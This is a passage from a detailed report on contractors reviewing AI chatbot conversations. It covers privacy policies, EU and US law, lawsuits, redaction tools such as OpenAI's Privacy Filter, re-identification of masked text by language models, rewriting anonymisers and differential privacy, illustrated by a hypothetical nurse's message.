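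All six companies appeared to use chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats. The policies allowed companies to train on uploaded files and on health and biometric information that users disclosed. King and colleagues also found that learning what a company does can take a lot of reading, since OpenAI, for instance, relied on at least six separate policies.

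In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek, but not Meta's or Microsoft's chatbots. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he collected privacy policies, help pages, and the warnings and settings that appear in the chatbots themselves. When the documents were ambiguous, he recorded the ambiguity as a finding rather than guess what the company meant.

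All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. At least two let a single click on a feedback button override an opt-out for the entire conversation. Christakis also found that some safety scores, which systems assign when screening chats for abuse, may be kept for seven years. He describes the providers' practices overall as "structural opacity" rather than abuse.

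Both studies rely on what companies publish, so they cannot establish whether a company follows its own rules or how much contractors actually see, which could be more than the policy allows or much less. Policies also change quickly. OpenAI's current help page has a warning similar to Google's, though users have to leave the chat window to find it.

### Sealed Mode

Among his ten recommendations, Christakis says companies should tell users in the interface that people may read their chats, stop feedback clicks from overriding an opt-out, and describe which vendors see readable text. He also recommends that, where feasible, companies notify users when someone escalates their conversations for review, or give them a log of the kinds of access that occurred. A notice would let the nurse ask her lawyer before the hearing whether the review mattered.

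Christakis's most ambitious proposal is Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for sensitive subjects such as health. The company would not use conversations there for training, advertising or personalising other chats. It would keep them for a strictly limited time and minimise human review. Encryption and related techniques would restrict what staff could open. Christakis describes this as a move from promises to constraints, because a company can break a promise or change it in the next version of its terms, while a technical barrier is harder to get around.

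OpenAI keeps temporary chats out of training and the user's history, but may retain a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. During that time, the user relies on the company's promise about who will read it.

Sealed Mode would work only if people recognised that a conversation would be sensitive before starting it. The nurse might choose a health mode for her question about sertraline, but someone who begins by asking for help with a rota and ends up describing a breakdown probably would not. A company could use software to detect sensitive subjects and suggest the mode, but only after the user had typed something. The proposal would also remove from ordinary review many of the medical conversations in which bad replies do the most harm. Christakis does not prescribe a technical design and acknowledges that his recommendations need testing.

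### The voice-assistant precedent

Technology companies faced the same complaint in 2019, when reporters revealed that people listened to recordings from Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. Bloomberg reported on Amazon's reviewers in April. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, including about 150 made although no one had said the wake-up phrase. Later that month, a contractor told The Guardian that Siri recordings included medical consultations and couples having sex.

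Apple suspended its programme, apologised, and resumed it in the autumn for users who opted in. It also had its own employees, rather than contractors, listen to the recordings. Google paused its reviews, then kept audio for human review only if users agreed. Amazon left review on by default but added a setting to refuse it. Companies could therefore obtain recordings under stricter conditions, but these changes don't show how much worse the resulting assistants were.

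The lawsuits ended without a court deciding whether such review was lawful. Apple agreed to pay $95 million, with payments capped at $20 per device, and Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million. Both companies denied wrongdoing. In 2023 Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty to settle US government claims about how long it kept children's Alexa recordings, not who listened to them.

Much of the case against Apple and Google concerned accidental recordings, and chatbot users who object to people reading their chats today cannot make that argument. But they can point out that companies already know people object to hidden listeners. Google asked users for permission before letting reviewers listen to voice recordings, but it has people review some Gemini chats unless the user turns off saved activity.

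### Duties under European law

Companies that serve people in the European Union have to justify human review under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If the nurse lived in Ireland, the company would need a legal basis for each use of her message. The GDPR lists six, and three are relevant to most commercial uses: her consent, a contract with her, and the company's legitimate interests.

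Her contract covers the processing needed to answer her question. The argument that it also covers a contractor reading the question a week later is much weaker, because she already has her answer. Consent would cover the review if she gave it freely and knew what she was agreeing to. In the 2019 Planet49 case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent, so a training setting that is on by default would not be enough.

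A company is therefore likely to rely on legitimate interests. It would have to identify a lawful interest and show that the review is necessary for it and that the user's interests do not outweigh it. The user's reasonable expectations count in that last step, and she has a right to object. In December 2024, European regulators accepted that legitimate interests can in principle be a legal basis for developing AI models. But a company that mentions human review only on a help page weakens its case, because users can hardly expect a practice they have never heard of.

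Italy's regulator found that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for processing data. Constantin reports that the regulator fined the company €15 million, including €9 million for this violation, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign on Italian television and radio. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The decision concerned training in general, not contractors who read chats, and a regulator's interpretation carries less weight than a court's.

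#### Purpose and necessity

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. On its own, this rule does little to restrict review, since a company can name "improving our models" as a purpose from the start. It restricts review more if the wording is too vague to tell users what will happen. Christakis recommends that companies separate operating the service from improving it, in both their explanations and settings.

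Data minimisation is probably a greater obstacle. A company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, and this limits what each reviewer may see. Someone who checks whether a reply is condescending may need the conversation, but seldom needs the summary of the user's earlier chats that Project Lily reviewers could see. OpenAI would have to explain why the summary was necessary for that task. It could answer that reviewers need the summary to judge whether the chatbot used its memories well, but this would justify showing it only for replies that drew on those memories.

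#### Health and other special categories

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and several other subjects. A company may not process this information unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. For chatbot conversations, the realistic exception is explicit consent.

This is a serious problem for human review because any large pool of chats is bound to contain information that the law protects, even though the sensitive subjects counted in the WildChat study do not exactly match the legal categories. The nurse's two years on sertraline, for example, are health information. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that one sensitive item is enough to bring a whole block of mixed data under the prohibition if the company collects the data as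 a block and cannot separate it.

A company could filter out conversations about health before review, or ask for explicit consent to include them. It might also argue that it never set out to collect health data, but that argument is weaker for a company that invites users to ask its chatbot about symptoms than for one that receives a medical fact by accident.

#### Contracts with reviewers' employers

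A company that hires another firm to handle data must have a contract that binds the firm to the company's instructions. The contract must cover confidentiality, security and the deletion or return of the data, and the firm needs permission before it brings in a subcontractor. A reviewer who pasted a conversation into another company's chatbot would break rules like these.

These contracts let the original company punish misuse, but they do not make the review lawful if the company has no valid legal basis for it. Christakis adds that users usually cannot find out which vendors have seen their conversations or what safeguards apply.

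### The duty to inform after EDPS v SRB

When a company collects people's data, it must tell them what it will do with the data and who will receive it, or at least what kinds of recipient. In EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice rejected a version of the argument, sometimes made by companies, that this duty does not apply if they remove names before sharing the data because the recipient then gets nothing that identifies anyone.

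The case arose from the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that the board had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

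The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that coded data may be personal for an organisation that has the key without being personal for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. The duty to inform, however, depends on whether the data is personal for the organisation that collects it, at the time of collection. The board knew who had written the comments, so it should have disclosed Deloitte as the recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify the writers.

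Constantin applies this to Project Lily and concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, even if no contractor could identify them. The comparison is sound because, although the court was interpreting a separate regulation for EU institutions, that regulation's rules on these points match the GDPR's, and the court reads the two in the same way. OpenAI therefore could not use its Privacy Filter as a reason not to tell users about its contractors.

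The ruling does not settle how detailed the information must be. The GDPR allows a company to name categories of recipient, and OpenAI could say that "service providers" is such a category. Its critics could answer that the law also requires information to be clear and easy to find, and that most people would take the term to mean a hosting company, not a person rating their messages. The ruling also helps companies because, if redaction actually prevents contractors from identifying anyone, the text may not count as personal data in the contractors' hands.

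The duty extends in principle to people like the nurse's husband, whose data the company gets from someone else. But the GDPR makes an exception when informing such people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company would have a strong case for using this exception, because it would otherwise have to search its users' chats for names and contact every person it found.

### Lawsuits in the United States

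The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy act, which King and colleagues consider the strongest state law, gives residents the right to know what information a company has collected about them, to delete or correct it, and to limit the use of sensitive information, but it does not forbid collection. Users who object to human review have therefore sued, alleging deception and lack of consent.

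In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that the company misled them about how private their conversations were, and that outside firms review millions of chats without users' consent. The case is at an early stage, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

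A parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii on 13 October. The complaint, also covered in Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*, concerns training on children's chats, not specifically human review. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that the children are 12 and 16. Their lawyers argue that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. If so, OpenAI could not use those terms to show consent. The plaintiffs seek restitution for alleged unjust enrichment and an equity stake in the company. No court had ruled on the claims when they were reported.

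OpenAI has a partial answer in its privacy policy, which excludes children under 13 and requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission. The complaint alleges that a child can get an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". A court may have to decide how much weight to give the age rules if OpenAI does so little to check users' ages.

OpenAI will probably defend the adult users' suit as it has defended an older one. Amargo Couture, a Californian, accused the company of disclosing her prompts to Meta and Google. In July 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss her suit on the grounds that she had accepted its privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit*, 2026). It repeated the argument in August and pointed out that its terms and policy expressly tell users that third parties may receive their prompts (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes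 Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). If a court accepts that reasoning for advertising companies, it would probably accept it for contractors working under OpenAI's instructions.

Other rulings on AI and privacy have gone both ways. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites a case against Invoca, whose software records calls to its clients' customer support lines. In November 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim under the state's wiretapping law, which restricts when outsiders can listen in on a conversation without consent. ChatGPT users would find such a claim harder to make because OpenAI is itself a party to the conversation, and its contractors might count as an extension of the company. A vendor that used the conversations to build its own products would be easier to portray as an outsider.

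Plaintiffs may also struggle to show that anyone read their own chats. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a complaint about Gemini's alleged access to private emails and messages because the plaintiffs had not specified clearly enough what data Google accessed or what harm they might face. They may try again. OpenAI does not tell users when its reviewers have read their chats, so Christakis's proposed access log would give users evidence they currently cannot get without a court order.

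### Whether a notice counts as consent

The case for treating a published policy as consent starts with ordinary contracts, whose terms people accept without reading when they rent a car or open a bank account. Courts usually hold them to those terms. If companies had to prove that each user had understood every clause, few online services could operate. OpenAI also lets users opt out and keep using ChatGPT. Users are not entirely naive about privacy, either. In a survey by Tran and colleagues, ChatGPT users doubted, on average, that their chats would stay private, yet more than a third had discussed their personal finances with the chatbot.

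Users who doubt that a chat is private have not necessarily agreed to let a contractor read it. American courts have also been unwilling to treat every published term as accepted. In August 2026 a California federal judge refused to send a Grok user's privacy suit to Texas, because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms that required it, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The decision was about where to hold the case, but users who have not had fair notice of the terms can hardly have consented to human review through them.

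Even conspicuous terms may be too general. In Calhoun v. Google (2024), a federal appeals court held that a judge must ask whether a reasonable user reading the company's disclosures would understand that she was agreeing to the particular practice. OpenAI's help page would probably pass that test, since it mentions human access and gives model improvement as one of the reasons. Its privacy policy is less likely to pass, because its list of vendors does not disclose that some of them employ people to rate conversations. A court might then have to decide whether users who accepted the policy also accepted the practices described on the help page.

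The argument for implied consent is weakest when a company describes human review in one document and asks users to accept another. Companies could avoid much of the dispute by disclosing human review in a sentence in the chat window, as Google has done. Some users would respond by leaving out details that the chatbot needs to help them. But a company that stays silent to prevent this is relying on users to disclose things they would have withheld from a human reader, which makes it difficult to argue that they consented to human review.

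## Redacting conversations before review

Redaction can hide the name of the nurse's husband before a contractor opens the task. If she is only notified that a contractor may read her message, the contractor will still see the name.

In April, OpenAI (2026) released a version of Privacy Filter, the model it uses on Project Lily's prompts. Anyone can download it, and a model card explains the design and reports test results. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can mask conversations without sending them to an outside service. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version internally. The published results are for the released version, and the internal one may catch more identifiers or mask different things.

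### How Privacy Filter works

Privacy Filter has labels for eight kinds of information:

- names of private people, including usernames
- addresses and other specific locations
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web and IP addresses
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets such as passwords

The labels cover private individuals, so the filter should mask a neighbour's name but leave a president's.

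The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability for each of 33 classes. One class is background, for text that stays unmasked. The other 32 combine the eight labels with four positions, because a token can begin a masked stretch, continue it, end it or be all of it.

Suppose the model splits "Neil Pruitt" into "Neil", "Pru" and "itt". It gives a probability of 0.9 that "Neil" begins a name and 0.9 that "itt" ends one. It gives "Pru" a probability of 0.45 of being the middle of a name and 0.55 of being background. Software that took the most likely class for each token separately would leave "Pru" visible. Privacy Filter avoids this with span decoding, which scores whole sequences of classes and allows only those where every span that begins also ends. The sequence that masks the full name scores 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.36. Leaving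 all three tokens visible scores at most 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1, or less than 0.01, so the decoder masks the name.

The decoder also adds a user-adjustable bonus or penalty for moves from one class to another. A bonus for starting and continuing masked stretches catches more identifiers but hides more harmless words. The opposite setting keeps the text more readable but leaves more names unmasked. OpenAI warns that both mistakes can be harmful in medical, legal and educational settings, where excess masking can remove context that a reviewer needs.

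### How often identifiers get through

Researchers measure these mistakes with recall and precision. Recall is the share of identifying tokens that the filter masks, and precision is the share of masked tokens that really were identifying. A filter could reach perfect recall by masking everything, so researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

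On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark in six languages, Privacy Filter has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.94, which gives an F1 of 0.96. For every 100 identifying tokens, it masks 98, along with about six that don't identify anyone.

Performance is much worse on SPY, a synthetic collection of medical consultations and legal questions that is closer to the nurse's case. The filter's F1 there is only 0.545, though it rises to 0.962 after fine-tuning on a tenth of the training examples. Part of that gain may be bad for people like Neil. SPY's labels cover only the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's name counts as an error, and fine-tuning trains the filter not to do it. If a company adapted its filter to labels like these, reviewers would still see the name of the nurse's husband, even though her own details were masked.

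The filter also depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. OpenAI tested it on short English examples in which a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the identifier, came after it, or was missing.

| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
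| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All eight labels | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

Email addresses all look alike, but a row of digits could be a phone number or a part number. The model card also gives a recall of 0.956 for what appears to be the same English set with the clue first, and does not explain why this differs from 0.863. In eleven other languages, recall on that kind of example was between 0.715 and 0.821.

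The distance between related statements also causes errors. In one test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The filter misses the number more often when the two statements are further apart. Long chatbot conversations could easily contain references like this.

A small error rate adds up over a conversation. If a conversation contains five identifiers and the filter catches each one independently with probability 0.98, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. At a recall of 0.863, the chance is about 52 per cent. If reviewers read 50,000 such conversations a day, nearly 5,000 would contain a visible identifier even at a recall of 0.98.

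These are illustrative assumptions. The benchmark's recall of 0.98 is measured per token, and one name may contain several tokens. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because an unfamiliar language or format can defeat the filter throughout a conversation. Misses would then be concentrated in fewer conversations, each of which would reveal more.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the released model on 32 benchmarks and counted an identifier as caught only if the filter marked its exact boundaries. On SPY's medical text, recall was 0.818. At that rate, a conversation with five identifiers would have at least one left wholly or partly unmasked about 63 per cent of the time, although some inexact matches reveal nothing useful. Precision was 0.324, so about two-thirds of the masked stretches counted as errors. This overstates the error rate, since some of those stretches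 must be the names of relatives and other people whom SPY does not label.

Uppala also found that the filter did much worse outside the Latin alphabet. On a general test of finding people's names, its F1 score was 0.40 in English but 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The test uses encyclopaedic text, so many of the names probably belong to public figures whom the filter is supposed to leave alone. But this does not explain the gap between languages, and someone who writes to a chatbot in Ukrainian may well get less protection.

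OpenAI recommends that people check the filter's work on sensitive material. But these reviewers must read text that may still contain names the filter missed.

### The nurse's message after masking

Applied to the nurse's message, the filter would probably produce this:

> I'm the school nurse in a town of 3,000. I've been on sertraline for two years and I want to be off it before my custody hearing on [date]. My husband, [name], who works at Dunmore Feed, will use it against me. How fast can I stop?

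The hearing date is a borderline case, but the filter would probably also mask it, since OpenAI's demonstration masks the date of a product launch. Her job, her medicine, the size of her town and her husband's employer remain because none of the eight labels covers them. This is partly deliberate, as OpenAI trained the model to prioritize personal identifiers and often to preserve context that is not strongly linked to a person.

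The nurse never gave her own name, so the filter had little about her to remove. A reviewer who looked up Dunmore Feed could find the town, and a town of 3,000 probably has only one or two school nurses. Once the reviewer knew who she was, they could easily find her husband's name.

### Indirect identifiers

The details that remain are indirect identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. If a country has 2,000 towns of this size, each with one school nurse, her job and the size of her town leave 2,000 candidates. Perhaps 20 of those nurses are involved in a custody dispute, and only one of those 20 has a husband who works at Dunmore Feed.

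Statisticians have known for decades that a few personal details can identify someone when combined. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's 2000 estimate that postal code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87 per cent of Americans. A publisher can reduce this risk in a table by replacing exact birth dates with years and postal codes with regions, until every row matches several others. This is harder to do with a conversation because it has no columns, and any phrase in it may help identify the person.

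*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that redaction cannot guarantee privacy in free text. Whether a phrase is private depends on context that a tagging program lacks, and "secrets have no borders". A filter may miss private information or have to delete almost everything. This is a strong objection to calling masked conversations anonymous, but a weaker one to masking them, since the paper accepts that redaction can reduce the risk by some unknown amount.

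### What a model can infer from one conversation

Readers can also work out things that the user never stated, and language models do this well. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from an American health survey. They had one language model play each person, with instructions not to volunteer personal information, and another play a supportive chatbot. A model that had not seen the profile then tried to infer 21 attributes from the conversation, including occupation, marital status and mental health conditions.

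The model's first guesses recovered 33 per cent of the average profile, or about seven of the 21 attributes. Allowing three guesses per attribute raised this to 41 per cent. In the worst case, the model recovered 11 attributes at the first guess and 15 with three. Those attributes described a 43-year-old female medical practitioner with a child, an anxiety disorder and depression, who had been in counselling within the past year. Privacy Filter has labels for almost none of the 21 attributes, so masking would probably have changed little.

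Some of the attributes have only two or three values, which makes them easier to guess. The simulated users also talked more about their symptoms than patients in real counselling transcripts, and less about age, sex, education and where they lived. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably overestimated how much people reveal about their mental health and underestimated how much people reveal about their demographics. Demographic facts are often more useful than mental health details for finding a person.

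In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) presented what they describe as the first comprehensive study of such inference, and found that existing anonymisation tools did not prevent it. *GraphProfiler* (2026) reported a success rate of 86.7 per cent on a synthetic benchmark of eight attributes, using indirect cues in people's ordinary online posts.

### Matching masked text to a person

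Inference can lead to identification when someone searches for a person who fits the description. Wen and Li measured how well language models do this, using interviews whose subjects they already knew. They generated 822 synthetic interviews about work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum, and removed the direct identifiers. The models wrote search queries from details in the interviews, read the results and named candidates.

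The five best configurations identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. The main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91 per cent of the time. Without search, three models with downloadable weights still identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people from what they had retained in training. When the six strongest configurations with search reported high confidence in a guess, they were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time.

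Wen and Li then used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, to mask 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved. At least one model still identified the person in 85 per cent of them, and average accuracy fell only from 75 to 62 per cent. Presidio had changed 0.42 per cent of the characters, because most of the clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time. Uppala found that Privacy Filter catches personal information better than Presidio, but a tool that is better at finding names would still leave those phrases in place.

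The people in this test had published a lot about themselves, so the results exaggerate the risk to an average chatbot user. A more realistic test used 1,250 interviews with professionals that Anthropic published in December 2025. Wen and Li found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4 per cent. Even that rate may be too high for ordinary conversations, since the interviewers asked people to describe their work in detail. But if it applied to 50,000 conversations a day, 1,700 users would still be identifiable.

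In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to human review, using redacted records of people's interactions with AI systems. AI agents traced some of these records to specific individuals by checking details against public sources. In another test, agents linked records to people without being asked to identify anyone. A contractor who breaks the rules by pasting a conversation into an outside chatbot could therefore unintentionally cause it to identify the user.

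*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how such matching can work on a large scale. A language model extracts clues from a person's writing, and software compares them with thousands of known profiles. A model then reasons about the closest matches and gives a confidence score, so the system can decline to name anyone when the evidence is weak. When the researchers matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles and required 99 per cent of matches to be correct, the reasoning step raised the share of users found from 4.4 to 45.1 per cent.

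In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent open access to the web and summaries of what 338 Hacker News users had posted. It correctly identified 226 of them, and 90 per cent of its identifications were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. These users had made little effort to hide, since they had linked their accounts to LinkedIn before the researchers removed the links. They had also posted much more text than one conversation provides.

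Tianshi Li, one of the two researchers behind *AgentDoxx*, had drawn attention to Anthropic's interviews within a day of their release. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work and had a model search for matching publications. The model found the right work for six, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. Some of the works were theses, which identify the scientist because they have a single author.

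Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That is reasonable if the participants knew they were speaking for publication, although Li points out that the interviewer had assured some of them that nothing would be personally attributed to them. A company that masks users' private chats before contractors read them cannot give the same answer, because those users have not agreed to publish anything.

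### Readers who already know something

The greater danger may come from a contractor who recognises someone, since most have no reason to investigate a stranger and many have a quota to meet. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested how much an acquaintance could learn. They gave a simulated attacker three reworded facts about a person, had it find the best match in a collection of masked records, and measured how much of the original information that record still contained.

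For chatbot conversations from WildChat, the attacker found the right record 97 per cent of the time when the text was untouched and 82 per cent of the time after Microsoft's commercial Azure tool had masked it. By the researchers' measure, 74 per cent of the information remained available after masking, in both the conversations and a set of patient descriptions from medical exams. Untouched records scored 85 per cent, so masking lowered the score by only about 11 percentage points.

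One of the nurse's neighbours might already know that she works at the school, that her husband works at Dunmore Feed, and that they are fighting over custody. If the neighbour read her masked message, they could recognise her and learn about the sertraline. The neighbour would not have to be a contractor to see the message, because text prepared for reviewers can leak. 404 Media based its report on Project Lily partly on leaked prompts.

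After EDPS v SRB, a company might argue that masked text is not personal data when a contractor holds it. That argument is harder to defend when trying to identify the user costs less than a dollar, at least for messages as specific as the nurse's.

### Rewriting by a language model

Masking tools work from a fixed list of categories, but a language model can look for any detail that could identify a particular person. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to anonymize text. One model tries to infer eight attributes from a text: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. A second model receives those guesses and rewrites the passages that made them possible. The two models repeat these steps on each new version until the first can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

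Their example of what masking misses is a comment by someone who had walked past a stadium after final exams to see the "left shark", a dancer who became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl. The comment names no place, so a masking tool has nothing to remove, but a model can still work out that the writer lived in Glendale, where the game took place. A model that rewrites the comment can leave out the reference to the shark.

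After a few rounds, the nurse's message might read like this:

> I work in healthcare. I've been on sertraline for two years and I want to be off it before a court hearing in a few weeks. Someone close to me will use it against me. How fast can I stop?

This version hides more than the masked one and is easier to read. The reviewer can also tell from "in a few weeks" how urgent the question is, which masking had hidden, without learning the date. But the reviewer can no longer tell that the hearing concerns custody or that the other party is her husband. The sertraline remains because health is not one of the eight attributes. If the company added health, the model might write "an antidepressant" instead, and a reviewer could not judge the advice as precisely, since some antidepressants are harder to stop than others.

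The company would also have to rewrite the chatbot's replies to match. If Reply B still mentioned a school nurse and a custody hearing on 14 May, changing her message would do little to protect her privacy.

Staab and colleagues measured the effect on comments from 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the attributes correctly from the original text and 66.3 per cent after masking with Azure. Three rounds of rewriting reduced its accuracy to about 45 per cent, and five rounds to 41.6 per cent. After three rounds, the model still identified 46 per cent of countries but only 1.3 per cent of cities. Some of its remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as that someone who discusses lipstick is a woman.

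In a study, 50 participants rated how well rewritten and masked versions of synthetic texts preserved the original meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.79 after one round of rewriting, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Masked text scored only 0.47, and it also protected privacy less well than rewriting. Each further round of rewriting improved privacy but lost some of the meaning.

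### Rewriting against web search

Hiding eight attributes may not stop a model that can search the web, because a person's most distinctive detail may be something else, such as an unusual project. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a system designed to deal with this. First, a model with web search looks for details in the text that could identify the person. AURA then masks the risky passages and generates several replacements for them. It picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties by how much useful information each version keeps.

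The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that a model had already linked to a person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. Three different models then tried to identify the interviewees again. The table gives the range of results across the three models and the share of information that remained.

| Method | People still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
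| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions on what to keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting, as in Staab and colleagues | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

AURA did better than repeated rewriting in both columns. When the two systems hid the same eight attributes, they protected people about equally well, and AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more information. The uncertainty range for that difference is 0.1 to 12.7 points, so the advantage could be very small. AURA's stronger protection came from choosing which details to hide for each person.

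The information measure counts combinations of a fact about the speaker and a theme of the interview, such as a person's job and their attitude to AI. This suits researchers who study interviews, but it does not measure whether a reviewer could still judge a chatbot's reply. In one version, AURA kept 95 per cent of the facts about the interview's themes but only 75 per cent of the facts about the speaker. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, the right answer often depends on facts about that person.

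AURA also offers no formal guarantee of the kind that differential privacy provides. In some tests no one was identified, but with only 53 interviews, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. A stronger model might also identify people whom these three missed. A company can limit future attacks on its raw conversations by deleting them, but it cannot better protect rewritten text that has already leaked.

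Wen and Li also tried replacing true details with plausible false ones in their 143 synthetic interviews. This reduced the models' average accuracy from 75 to 34 per cent, although some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details would be dangerous in medical conversations, because if the software replaced sertraline with another drug, a reviewer might approve advice that was wrong for the nurse. They can also direct suspicion at someone unconnected to the conversation, since a model that ignored the true answer in its search results usually named another specific person.

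The other approach was to delete only the phrases that help an attacker. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks, including the attackers' searches, and had it mark the risky passages in new interviews. Deleting those passages reduced accuracy to 35 per cent while changing 2.6 per cent of the characters. *GraphProfiler* offers related evidence from online posts. It cites the posts behind each inference, and removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random.

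Targeted deletion would let a company tailor the redaction to the reviewer's task. A contractor who checks the reply to the nurse for flattery could work from a heavily rewritten message that omits the name of her medicine. A clinician who checks the withdrawal advice needs to know that she takes sertraline and has only a few weeks, but doesn't need to know about Dunmore Feed or the size of her town.

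## Differential privacy for ratings and preference data

Differential privacy (DP) sets a firm limit on what an attacker can learn from a trained model or another published result, whatever the attacker already knows. Redaction sets no such limit, because a company can't know what the next reader of a masked conversation already knows. DP can guard against memorisation, but it doesn't reduce exposure to reviewers.

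A company can use differential privacy (DP) when it generates synthetic conversations or compiles statistics about chatbot use. In alignment training, researchers apply DP either to the preference label alone or to the whole record, which consists of the user's message, two replies and the label.

### What the guarantee promises

Suppose a company could train a reward model on either of two datasets that are identical except that one contains the nurse's conversation and the other has someone else's in its place. DP training is deliberately random, so each dataset could produce many different models. Training is differentially private if every possible model is nearly as likely with one dataset as with the other. Someone who studies the finished model then can't tell with much confidence whether the nurse's conversation was in the data.

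In the formal definition, M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes E,

P(M(D) in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in E) + δ

Epsilon is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger privacy. Delta allows for a small probability that the epsilon limit fails, and researchers often set it to about one in 100,000.

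*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the privacy guarantee as a limit on an attacker's odds, which can change by a factor of at most e^ε when delta is zero. If an attacker starts with no idea which of two replies a reviewer preferred, studying the model could make them at most 73 per cent sure at an epsilon of 1, 88 per cent at 2 and 99.97 per cent at 8. Real attacks usually fall short of these limits, but an epsilon of 8 guarantees very little on its own.

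The guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning general facts that also apply to the nurse. If thousands of conversations show that people feel dizzy when they suddenly stop taking sertraline, the model can learn this and tell anyone who asks, including her husband.

### What counts as one record

An epsilon means little unless the company states what it counts as one record. If a record is a single label, D and D′ differ only in one person's choice between two replies, so a model could reproduce the nurse's entire message without breaking the guarantee.

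If the record is a conversation, the differential privacy guarantee covers the message, the replies and the label together, including what the nurse wrote about Neil.

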